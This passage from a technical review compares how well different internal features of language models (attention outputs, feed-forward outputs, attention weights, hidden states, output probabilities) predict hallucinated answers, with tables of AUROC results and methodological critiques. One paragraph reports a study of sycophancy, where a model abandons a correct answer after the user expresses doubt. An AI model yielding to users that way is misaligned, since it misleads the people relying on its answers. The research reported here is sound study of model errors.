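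Detectors transferred to the summaries better than the paper's overall conclusion of poor generalisation suggests. Those trained on dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions scored 0.67 and 0.65 on the summaries, close to the 0.70 of a detector trained on summaries.

Detectors were also worse at finding the model's own errors when they were trained on errors that people created on purpose. They scored 0.66 on summaries, 0.83 on dialogue replies and 0.71 on restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 when trained on the model's own errors. Results varied more when detectors trained on the model's errors were tested on artificial ones, with scores of 0.90 on dialogue replies and 0.94 on restaurant descriptions but only 0.17 on summaries.

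### Can the two studies be reconciled?

Token position could explain why attention outputs predicted errors better than feed-forward outputs on SQuAD but not on the summaries. Beigi and colleagues took their features before the model started its answer. At that point on SQuAD, the model still has to retrieve the answer from the passage, which only attention can do. CH-Wang and colleagues took their features from the response, where every token already has some of the answer before it. The feed-forward block can then combine the model's own words with whatever attention has retrieved, which might make its output the better predictor of unsupported claims. Position doesn't explain the large feed-forward advantage on TriviaQA, because Snyder and colleagues found only a small one at the same point in the prompt.

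The labels also mark different kinds of error. SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, so a typical error is choosing the wrong phrase. In the responses that CH-Wang and colleagues studied, claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts were 1.8 times as common as contradictions. Some of these claims come from the model's stored knowledge, such as the claim that a Nubian goat is a British breed. If feed-forward blocks recall such facts, their outputs could be the best place to detect unwanted recall, even in grounded tasks.

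On this reading, the source of the error matters more than the type of task. Both studies are compatible with the hypothesis, but they provide little support for it because it can accommodate either result. A better test would rank feed-forward and attention outputs separately for contradictions and for unsupported additions. CH-Wang and colleagues trained both feed-forward and attention detectors on summaries with each kind of error, but they compared the kinds of error, not the components. They found that unsupported additions were easier to detect at every layer.

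The difference in detectors is harder to dismiss. A convolutional network looks for patterns in small patches of its input, which works for images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring numbers in a hidden state have no such relationship, since their order is arbitrary. This mismatch could reduce a detector's accuracy by different amounts for attention and feed-forward outputs. A logistic regression ignores the order of its inputs, so the results of CH-Wang and colleagues don't have this problem. Retraining their simpler detectors on the outputs that Beigi and colleagues recorded would show how much of the large split between tasks remains.

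### Tests on newer models

The closest comparison to like-for-like on newer models uses questions about images. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) rebuilt the MHAD detector from its description in *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025). MHAD takes vectors from the first and last tokens, learns which layers and which vector entries to keep, and passes those to a four-layer classifier. They trained it separately on attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states from three models that accept both images and text. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs.

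| Questions | Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.838 |
| CRAG-MM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM | Pixtral-12B | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.763 |
| MMMU-Pro | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.707 |
| MMMU-Pro | Pixtral-12B | 0.822 | 0.810 | 0.792 |

Attention is ahead of feed-forward in five of the six cases, but only by 0.009 on average over all six. This is close to a tie, because the scores for a single cell typically varied by 0.01 to 0.05 from run to run and the test sets had only about 390 and 170 questions. Many of the questions require both recognising something in the picture and knowing facts about it, so no clear prediction follows from the hypothesis. But the results show that neither output has a large general advantage when the same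 detector is trained on both.

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *AURORA*, also found that attention predicted errors slightly better, using a different kind of feature. For each answer, they calculated how one training step on it would change the model's weight matrices. Their features describe how unevenly that change is spread over a matrix and how far it would rotate the matrix's main directions. A detector trained on features from the attention matrices in the last layers of Llama-3-8B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.965 on the HaluEval benchmark, against 0.956 for the feed-forward matrices. Averaged over four datasets, including three not used for training, the scores were 0.794 for attention and 0.765 for feed-forward.

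The attention detector had more features, because an attention block has four weight matrices and a feed-forward block has three, but that does not seem to explain its lead. Features from the matrix that produces the attention block's value vectors scored 0.962 and 0.780 by themselves, higher than features from all three feed-forward matrices together. However, these features describe how a block would learn from an answer, which may have little to do with how well the block's output predicts errors.

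The largest feed-forward advantage in newer models comes from a less equal comparison. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer in turn. They used 30 labelled examples to find the feed-forward neurons whose activation was most often highest for the correct answer, then had the best 0.1% vote on new questions. The attention method in the comparison, NoVo, takes a similar vote among attention heads, using the length of each head's output vector.

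Feed-forward neurons predicted errors better than attention outputs in all seven models, from Gemma-2-2B to Llama-2-13B, by an average of 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points over ten datasets. They also did better on the dialogue and summarisation parts of HaluEval, by 0.3 to 16 points, in all four models that Liu and colleagues tested. Under the hypothesis, attention should do better on these tasks because they are grounded.

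However, reducing a head's output to its length discards the vector's direction, which may contain most of the useful information. There were also far more neurons to choose from, since Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons and only 1,024 heads. The vote also compares several answers to the same question, which is easier than judging one answer alone. Liu and colleagues found that even the best neuron's values for true and false answers overlapped heavily across questions, because each question shifts both sets of values. A detector that has only the model's own answer can't correct for this shift by comparing alternatives.

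Model choice may matter as well, since the ranking of components in *TriLens* changes with architecture.

### Do the best predictors look like stored facts?

The neurons that Liu and colleagues selected don't behave much like memories of particular facts. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons chosen on questions about everyday physical tasks reached 69% accuracy on a science quiz, compared with 75% for neurons chosen on the quiz itself and 12.5% for chance. A memory of one fact would not help with so many unrelated questions. When Liu and colleagues used the model's output matrix to convert the best neurons' value vectors into words, they found no connection between the words and truth, and the vectors formed no clear clusters. Feed-forward outputs may therefore predict errors well for reasons that have little to do with fact storage.

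A component can also predict an error without having much influence on it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model gives a right answer and then abandons it because the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, the best feed-forward detector predicted these reversals with 97.3% accuracy, and the best hidden-state detector with 99.6%. Only a few attention heads predicted them well, although attention might be expected to hold the signal because the cause is in the prompt.

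The ranking changed when Genadi and colleagues intervened in the model, shifting its internal vectors away from the direction that the detectors associated with giving in. Doing this in attention heads raised the accuracy of the model's second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%, while doing it in feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy to 39.6%. The influential heads attended particularly to the user's expression of doubt, which fits the idea that attention brings in material from the prompt. The effect of this material was still easy to detect in the feed-forward outputs.

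Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar mismatch on closed-book questions. They asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, for example asking for the capital of "Norlandia". A single feed-forward neuron in layer 15 separated the two groups with 88% accuracy, but switching off the 500 neurons in that layer that best separated them did not change the model's behaviour. A detector trained on the output of a single attention head in layer 9 separated the groups perfectly, although the stored-facts hypothesis would favour feed-forward outputs on such questions. However, recognising an invented name is easier than recognising a wrong answer. The length of the vector that represents the name, before the first layer has processed it, was enough for 83% accuracy.

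## Can attention weights alone match hidden states?

Attention weights show where each head took information from, but not what the information was. On grounded tasks, detectors that use only these weights have done about as well as hidden-state detectors, and they often generalize better to new kinds of tasks. Attention weights can also predict errors on closed-book questions, but the studies that show this most clearly don't compare them with hidden states.

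### Turning weights into features

Written as a formula, the lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues is:

lookback ratio = A_text / (A_text + A_new)

Here A_text and A_new are a head's average attention weights per token on the supplied text and on the model's own output. Suppose the text has eight tokens and the model has written two. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the text and 0.4 on the output, the averages are 0.6/8 = 0.075 and 0.4/2 = 0.2, so its ratio is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.2), or about 0.27. If the head shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, the averages become 0.1125 and 0.05, and the ratio rises to about 0.69. A head that weights all tokens equally has a ratio of 0.5, however long the text is.

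In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use the total weight on the text, which is 0.6 and then 0.9 in this example. This total tends to fall as the answer grows, because the text makes up a smaller share of the tokens a head can attend to, so they propose giving the detector that share as an extra feature. They also try the entropy of the weights on the text, the average similarity between a head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer, and the Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between a head's weights and the layer's average. They use the similarity score to test the idea that heads lose their separate focus when a model makes something up.

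Entropy measures how spread out a head's attention weights are. With base-2 logarithms, equal weights on four tokens have an entropy of 2, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24. The entropy would be the same if the 0.97 were on an irrelevant token, so it doesn't show whether the head is attending to relevant tokens.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each head's weights as a graph, with tokens as nodes and weights as the strengths of the links. They suspected that hallucinations coincide with bottlenecks in the flow of information, which mathematicians study through the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Here the Laplacian is D − A. A contains the weights, and D has the average weight that each token receives, from itself and from later tokens, on its diagonal.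 No token can attend to a later one, so everything above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are just its diagonal entries:

eigenvalue for a token = average weight it receives − weight it puts on itself

Suppose a token puts an attention weight of 0.1 on itself, and the three tokens after it put 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 on it. The average of these four weights is 0.4, and subtracting the token's weight on itself gives its eigenvalue, 0.3. The method, LapEigvals, keeps up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head and compresses them together into 512 numbers for a logistic regression.

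### Lookback ratios on grounded tasks

Chuang and colleagues made the best-known comparison with hidden states in 2024. The chat version of Llama-2-7B summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions, each given with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches of its output. In the easier of two settings, the detector classified whole stretches, each entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the other, it classified every window of eight tokens, and a window counted as wrong if it overlapped a marked stretch. The table gives AUROC, using layer 28 for the hidden state.

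| Setting | Trained on | Tested on | Hidden state | Lookback ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches | Questions | Questions | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.888 |
| Marked stretches | Questions | Summaries | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Questions | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| Windows | Questions | Questions | 0.973 | 0.871 |
| Windows | Summaries | Summaries | 0.952 | 0.853 |
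| Windows | Questions | Summaries | 0.577 | 0.661 |
| Windows | Summaries | Questions | 0.588 | 0.660 |

On marked stretches, attention weights and hidden states each do better on two of the four tests. Tests on windows are more realistic, because nobody marks the errors in advance when a model is in use. In those tests, hidden states score 0.10 higher than attention weights on the training task and 0.07 to 0.08 lower on the other task.

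The hidden-state detector's scores of 0.973 and 0.952 may be inflated. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from one response ended up in both the training and test data, the detector, with its 4,096 inputs, could score well partly by recognising the response. The lookback detector has 1,024 inputs and fits even its training data less closely, with a training AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88.

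Adding more hidden states didn't improve transfer. A detector using hidden states from four layers (16,384 numbers) scored 0.588 and 0.592 on the new tasks. Attention outputs did no better, scoring 0.56 to 0.61. The better transfer therefore comes from the attention weights specifically, not from the attention block in general.

Chuang and colleagues also used the detectors to guide what the model wrote. At each step the model generated eight candidate continuations, and they kept the one with the lowest predicted chance of being wrong. A lookback detector trained on one set of news summaries raised the share of correct summaries on another set, XSum, from 49.0% to 58.6%. With hidden-state detectors, the share was between 47.5% and 48.9%.

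The detector's weights indicate that some heads attended to the source more when the text was supported and others attended to it less, so lower attention to the source does not always signal hallucination. With the 100 most influential heads drawn from both types, the detector scored 0.83 and 0.81 on the transfer tests with marked stretches. With 100 heads of a single type, it scored at most 0.75. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second type keeps the answer consistent with what the model has already written.

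These patterns do not carry over directly from one model to another. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions on a hallucinated token. The paper's detector ignores the order of heads within a layer, so it can run on models it was not trained on. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points across 16 models and six datasets. But it also uses token probabilities, so the result doesn't show what attention weights can do alone.

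### A test on four models

Matys and colleagues compared attention weights with hidden states on Llama-2-7B and three newer models, again using eight-token windows and GPT-4o's labels. They trained detectors on either Natural Questions or CNN/Daily Mail summaries, then tested them on other question-answering and summarization datasets. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, first for the hidden state and then for attention, on the kind of task the detector was not trained on. The hidden-state score is the best of three layers. The attention feature is the total weight for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and the Jensen–Shannon distance for the other two models.

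| Model | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries to HotpotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.625 / 0.670 | 0.629 / 0.710 | 0.707 / 0.724 | 0.628 / 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.607 / 0.689 | 0.623 / 0.722 | 0.860 / 0.766 | 0.768 / 0.853 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.611 / 0.674 | 0.634 / 0.647 | 0.559 / 0.702 | 0.649 / 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.579 / 0.625 | 0.644 / 0.609 | 0.604 / 0.749 | 0.610 / 0.625 |

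Attention scores higher than the hidden state in 13 of the 16 cases. However, Matys and colleagues chose which heads to include using test-set results, which favours attention. For Llama-2 trained on questions, using every head would have lowered the XSum score from 0.670 to 0.582, below the hidden state's 0.625.

When the detectors were tested on a new dataset with the same kind of task, the better predictor depended on the task. The best hidden-state layer was ahead on questions for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.09, while attention was ahead on summaries for all four, by 0.01 to 0.03. Both tasks provide a source text, so having one isn't enough to make attention weights the better predictor.

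Matys and colleagues retrained the original lookback ratio detector for Llama-2 with their own prompts, and it transferred less well from summaries to questions than in the 2024 study. A detector trained on summaries reached only 0.52 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.66 originally. One trained on questions reached 0.68 on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, slightly above the original result. Matys and colleagues point out that the lookback ratio counts attention to the whole prompt, including instructions, which may make it sensitive to how the prompt is written. Their own scores count only attention to the supplied passage.

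### Ten features on the same two datasets

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison using their HaluProbe framework. They trained detectors on ten features from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B (a chat model derived from Llama) and tested them on HaluEval and on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

| Feature | Llama-2, HaluEval | Llama-2, summaries | Vicuna, HaluEval | Vicuna, summaries |
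|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Key-token attention ratio | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Attention entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of feed-forward neurons | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
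| Lowest token probability | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Worst token rank | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of outputs | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For Llama-2, the lookback ratio and the hidden state score almost the same on HaluEval, and the lookback ratio scores 0.09 higher on the summaries. For Vicuna, the lookback ratio scores higher on both. The best output-probability feature scores well below the lookback ratio in every case.

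The lookback ratio's lead on the summaries is smaller when right and wrong items count equally. Wang and colleagues report each detector's accuracy and the shares of wrong and right items it classified correctly. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the test items from Llama-2's summaries were wrong, so calling every item correct would be about 75% accurate, as good as the hidden-state detector. Averaging the two shares corrects for this imbalance and gives 0.81 for the lookback ratio and 0.75 for the hidden state.

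The Vicuna figures are less reliable. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracy on wrong items and the accuracy on right items, but for three entries it doesn't. For example, the lookback detector on HaluEval has an overall accuracy of 0.82, although it classified 83% of the wrong items and 84% of the right ones correctly.

The comparison also puts the hidden state at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues took it only from the last layer, while the lookback ratio came from heads in every layer. Hidden-state detectors often work best on middle layers. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, for instance, the best layer on HaluEval was about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

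The lookback ratio in HaluProbe may differ from the one Chuang and colleagues defined. HaluProbe's formula divides the attention weight on all earlier tokens by the weight on all tokens, including the current one. Because a head's weights add up to one, the result is one minus the weight the current token puts on itself. The formula doesn't distinguish the source text from the model's own earlier words. If Wang and colleagues' code follows it, the balance of attention between the two does not explain the feature's success.

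Every feature transferred poorly. These are the accuracies for Llama-2. The transfer figures for Vicuna are identical, which looks like a copying error.

| Feature | Summaries to HaluEval | Summaries to Natural Questions | HaluEval to summaries | HaluEval to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Key-token attention ratio | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
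| Hidden state | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The lookback ratio transferred from summaries to Natural Questions much better than the hidden state did, which agrees with the 2024 result. Detectors trained on HaluEval barely transferred to other datasets, whichever feature they used. Chuang and colleagues had avoided HaluEval because of a related concern that a detector might learn to tell GPT-3.5's answers from people's, since GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers to contrast with right answers from people.

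The lookback ratio was also the slowest feature to compute. Wang and colleagues report that it took 3.27 seconds per token, compared with 0.09 seconds for the hidden state. Better code may remove most of this difference, since Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that their attention-based detector adds less than 8% overhead to text generation. But Matys and colleagues note that flash attention, a common way to speed up transformers, does not make the attention weights available.

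### Do weights work without a source text?

HaluProbe doesn't show whether weights have an advantage only on grounded tasks. Wang and colleagues use HaluEval to study factual errors and the summaries to study unfaithful ones, so the tie on HaluEval could mean that weights have no advantage on closed-book questions. But the HaluProbe prompts may have included the supporting text that comes with HaluEval, because Wang and colleagues list 76% of Llama-2-7B's answers as correct, while the newer Llama-3.1-8B got only 34% of its valid answers right on the same benchmark in a 2026 study.

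*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives better evidence on closed-book questions. It covers four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and uses logistic regression for all the trained features. On TriviaQA, the lookback ratio scored an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87, and LapEigvals scored 0.82 to 0.87. On grade-school mathematics problems, the lookback ratio scored 0.82 to 0.84. The ratio detects something more general than neglect of a source, because these prompts contained no article and it could only compare attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own words.

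One candidate is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention although they mean little, such as the marker at the start of the text, spaces and punctuation. A token's sink score is the average weight it receives, which is a LapEigvals eigenvalue without the subtraction. A detector trained on each head's largest sink scores beat all six other ways of condensing attention weights in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most of its leads were around 1%, so these methods probably rely on much of the same information.

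The most useful sink scores generally came from layers where the length of the attention output also differed most between right and wrong answers, though this did not hold in every layer. The weights may therefore be a proxy for information that a detector could read directly from the attention outputs. Binkowski and colleagues describe the link between sinks and hallucinations as a correlation, and they did not alter the sinks to see whether hallucinations changed.

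Neither this study nor the original LapEigvals paper includes a hidden-state detector as a baseline. In the 2025 experiments, where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, LapEigvals reached 0.889 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Suresh and colleagues got lower scores, 0.78 and 0.85, from hidden states on the same questions, but they used two much older models and a different procedure. The signal in attention weights is therefore not confined to grounded tasks, but there is no comparable evidence that they outperform hidden states on closed-book questions.

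### One entropy value against 4,096 numbers

The study of quantized models found by far the largest advantage for hidden states. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each parameter compressed to four bits, on up to 400 items from each of four datasets. The models read a true or false answer supplied by the dataset instead of writing their own, and the detector used the hidden state at the answer's last token. The table gives the AUROC range across the three models for a linear detector on the best layer's hidden state and for attention entropy from the best of three layers.

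| Dataset | Hidden state | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904 to 0.915 | 0.489 to 0.603 |
| HaluEval, with supporting text | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.866 to 0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921 to 0.960 | 0.580 to 0.686 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.639 to 0.774 |

This comparison favors the hidden state, which gives a trained detector 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. The entropy score is a single number, averaged over all the heads in one layer, and involves no training. Some heads become more focused when an answer is wrong and others become less focused, so their signals can cancel out in the average.

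In the LapEigvals experiments, a baseline called AttentionScore combines tokens' attention weights on themselves into a single number, without training. It scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on six question sets with Llama-3.1-8B. When Binkowski and colleagues kept a separate value for each head and trained a logistic regression on these values, the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.84. A similar gain would bring attention entropy close to the hidden state on some of these datasets, but entropy may not benefit as much. In HaluProbe, a detector trained on attention entropy reached an accuracy of only 0.60 on HaluEval with Llama-2.

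Entropy worked well only on HaluEval, the one dataset with supporting text in the prompt. The study's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the text supports the answer. But the best scores came from the first layer, where each token's vector does not yet contain information from any other token. Attention there can depend on which tokens are present and where they are, but not on what the passage as a whole says. It could reflect whether the answer repeats a name from the passage, but it could equally reflect the answer's length or final punctuation mark. Testing a detector that uses only length and final punctuation would show how much of the 0.941 they explain.

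## How much do internal features add to output probabilities?

Detectors trained on hidden states clearly beat simple confidence scores, such as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Most of that advantage disappears when the simple score is replaced by a detector trained on the output probabilities from every token of the answer. In the closest comparison, which covered six combinations of model and dataset, the output-probability detector beat the hidden-state detector twice, roughly tied with it three times and lost once.

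### The information argument

At any one token, the model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state and nothing else:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The model computes its output probabilities p from the last hidden state h, using a final rescaling (norm) and the output matrix W. A detector that receives h could therefore compute p and apply any detector that uses p. With unlimited training data, the best detector using h must be at least as good as the best one using p.

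In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give a formal account of questions that a model must answer with YES or NO. The model's choice depends only on the margin, which is the logit (the score before the softmax) for YES minus the logit for NO. Each step from hidden state to margin to answer can lose information about the truth but can't add any.

The output probabilities p can preserve nearly all the information in the final hidden state h. In Llama-2-7B, the output matrix W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000, so someone with all 32,000 log-probabilities could normally solve for the rescaled hidden state. More information is lost when a researcher keeps only the top 20 probabilities or reduces the distribution to its entropy.

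In practice, that loss can help, because a detector with fewer inputs is less likely to memorise its training answers. This may be why Seo and colleagues' hidden-state detector did much better than output probabilities on familiar subjects but slightly worse on new ones.

The argument also applies only to the last hidden state. A hidden state from layer 15 may contain information that later layers discard, but it lacks the information that later attention blocks add from other tokens, so either state could be the better predictor.

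The argument fails when the probabilities come from every token and the hidden state comes from only one. Suppose a model writes "Tsar Peter I was born in 1984." and a detector uses the hidden state at the full stop. Any uncertainty about the year showed up in the probabilities a few tokens earlier. Attention may have carried some of that information forward, but the model uses the last hidden state at the full stop only to predict what comes next, so that state may not contain it. When a model samples its answer at random, the probability of the chosen token also depends on which token was drawn. The hidden state that produced the distribution is computed before the draw, so it can't contain the result.

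### Three ways to use output probabilities

The simplest way to use output probabilities is an untrained score, such as the mean log-probability. This takes almost no extra computation, but averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. An answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has a mean log-probability of −0.65, and so does an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.52. Taking the lowest probability instead of the mean would separate them, but it would also flag an answer for unusual wording.

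A researcher can also train a classifier on the output probability distribution at one token. Snyder and colleagues did this on factual questions and found that internal features nearly always predicted correctness better than the distribution did, although the token they used was usually a line break.

The most demanding way to use output probabilities is to train a classifier on the distributions at every token of the answer. The classifier can learn which tokens matter and take into account the probabilities of the alternatives at each one.

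Many of the improvements reported for internal features, including those of CH-Wang and colleagues, are only over untrained scores. These improvements reflect the benefit of training as well as of internal features, and often of choosing a better token.

### Hidden states against untrained scores

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested four models from the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B families on ten datasets and let them answer at any length. A linear detector predicted whether each answer was correct from the hidden state of one token, at the layer that worked best on validation data.

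Orgad and colleagues' main finding was that errors were easiest to detect at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used another language model to find these tokens. The table gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Model | Dataset | Lowest logit, whole answer | Lowest logit, answer words | Hidden state, last token | Hidden state, answer words |
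|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Math | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

At the answer words, the detector trained on hidden states beats the untrained logit score in every comparison, but the margin ranges from 0.04 on TriviaQA with Llama to 0.39 on Winobias with Mistral. The choice of token to read accounts for a good part of some gaps, and in two of the six rows the logit score at the answer words beats the trained detector at the last token. The large gaps on Winobias may arise because a model that follows a stereotype can be confidently wrong, which an untrained confidence score would miss but a trained detector could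 learn to recognise.

The advantage mostly disappeared on new datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually did better than chance but rarely better than the lowest logit. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

They also had the models write 30 answers to each question and used the detector to pick one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks in the table, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question that the model usually got wrong. They take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer internally and still write a wrong one. But they compared the detector only with picking the model's most likely answer, a random answer or the most common answer. A trained detector using the probabilities of all 30 answers might have chosen just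 as well.

### LOS-Net

In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) developed LOS-Net, a detector that learns from a whole sequence of output distributions. They point out that when a chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the other half might belong to a single token or be spread over 50 tokens with 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second, but a score that uses only the chosen token's probability is the same in both.

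For each token of the answer, LOS-Net sorts the model's output probabilities from highest to lowest and keeps the top 1,000. Sorting removes the link between probabilities and words, so the detector receives the shape of the distribution but not whether the most likely word was "Berlin" or "Malta". Sorting also lets the same detector run on models with different vocabularies.

Sorting also hides which candidate the model chose, so LOS-Net adds the chosen token's probability and rank. A learned matrix compresses the 1,000 sorted probabilities into a shorter vector, and the detector attaches this added information to it. A small transformer then processes the vectors for all the answer's tokens in order and produces one risk score. The detector has about a million parameters in total.

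Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on three of the datasets from the 2024 study: HotpotQA without its supporting documents, sentiment labels for IMDB film reviews, and questions about who played a role in a film. Each dataset had 10,000 training examples, according to the extended version of the paper, *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025). The table gives AUROC. The untrained column shows the best of six scores based on the chosen tokens' probabilities or logits, and the next column shows the better of two detectors trained on those tokens' probabilities and ranks.

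| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Trained, chosen tokens | LOS-Net | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB | 0.570 | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| Mistral-7B | Film roles | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.770 |
| Llama-3-8B | IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3-8B | Film roles | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.780 |

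Hidden states beat the best untrained score in every row, by 0.03 to 0.35. They clearly beat LOS-Net only on HotpotQA with Llama. LOS-Net is ahead on the film reviews with both models, and the two methods are nearly tied in the other three rows. On the four sets of factual questions, hidden states lead LOS-Net by an average of 0.012.

Training alone helped most on the film reviews, where a trained detector using only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks scored 0.907 with Mistral, compared with 0.570 for the best untrained method. Adding information about the alternatives to the chosen token raised the score by 0.015 to 0.059 in each row.

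The comparison could understate how well hidden states predict correctness. Bar-Shalom and colleagues include the hidden-state scores only for reference. Those scores are round numbers, as are the untrained scores that also appear in the 2024 study, so they may come from that study instead of a new training run. It is also unclear which token the hidden-state detector used. In the 2024 results above, using the answer words instead of the last token raised hidden-state scores by 0.02 to 0.18. LOS-Net might also improve if it were given the location of the answer words, as its developers suggest.

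With Mistral on HotpotQA, LOS-Net's AUROC falls only from 0.729 to 0.718 when it uses the top 10 probabilities, which contain over 99% of the total probability, instead of all 1,000. This matters for proprietary models, since OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 log-probabilities per token when the paper was written. The extended version also reports scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B, all higher than the untrained scores, but has no hidden-state detector for that model. It lists LOS-Net's lack of access to hidden states as a limitation, because they may contain further predictive information.

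### Log-probabilities as a time series

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), one of two 2026 methods with that name, uses the top 20 log-probabilities at each token and five summary numbers, including the chosen token's rank, the entropy of the alternatives and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A bidirectional recurrent network with about five million parameters processes these 25 numbers per token. It then averages its internal vectors over the 15% of tokens where they are longest, so that a long answer doesn't dilute a short burst of uncertainty.

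They trained it on about 60,000 responses and tested it on ten types of task, from summarisation to mathematics. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for wrong responses and the F1 for right ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression on summary statistics of the whole response scored 0.430, and the recurrent network 0.670. A transformer of about the same size scored 0.618, and a version of LOS-Net that Shapiro and colleagues rebuilt for 20 log-probabilities 0.613.

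They conclude that summary statistics discard useful information about how uncertainty develops. That is plausible, but the size of the gap between the logistic regression and the sequence models is misleading. The logistic regression scored below the random baseline of 0.507, which suggests a badly placed threshold. All the tasks share one threshold, so AUROC would be a fairer measure. The sequence models also receive each token's numbers separately, so some of their gain could come from this extra detail rather than from token order. Shuffling the tokens would show how much of the gain depends on order.

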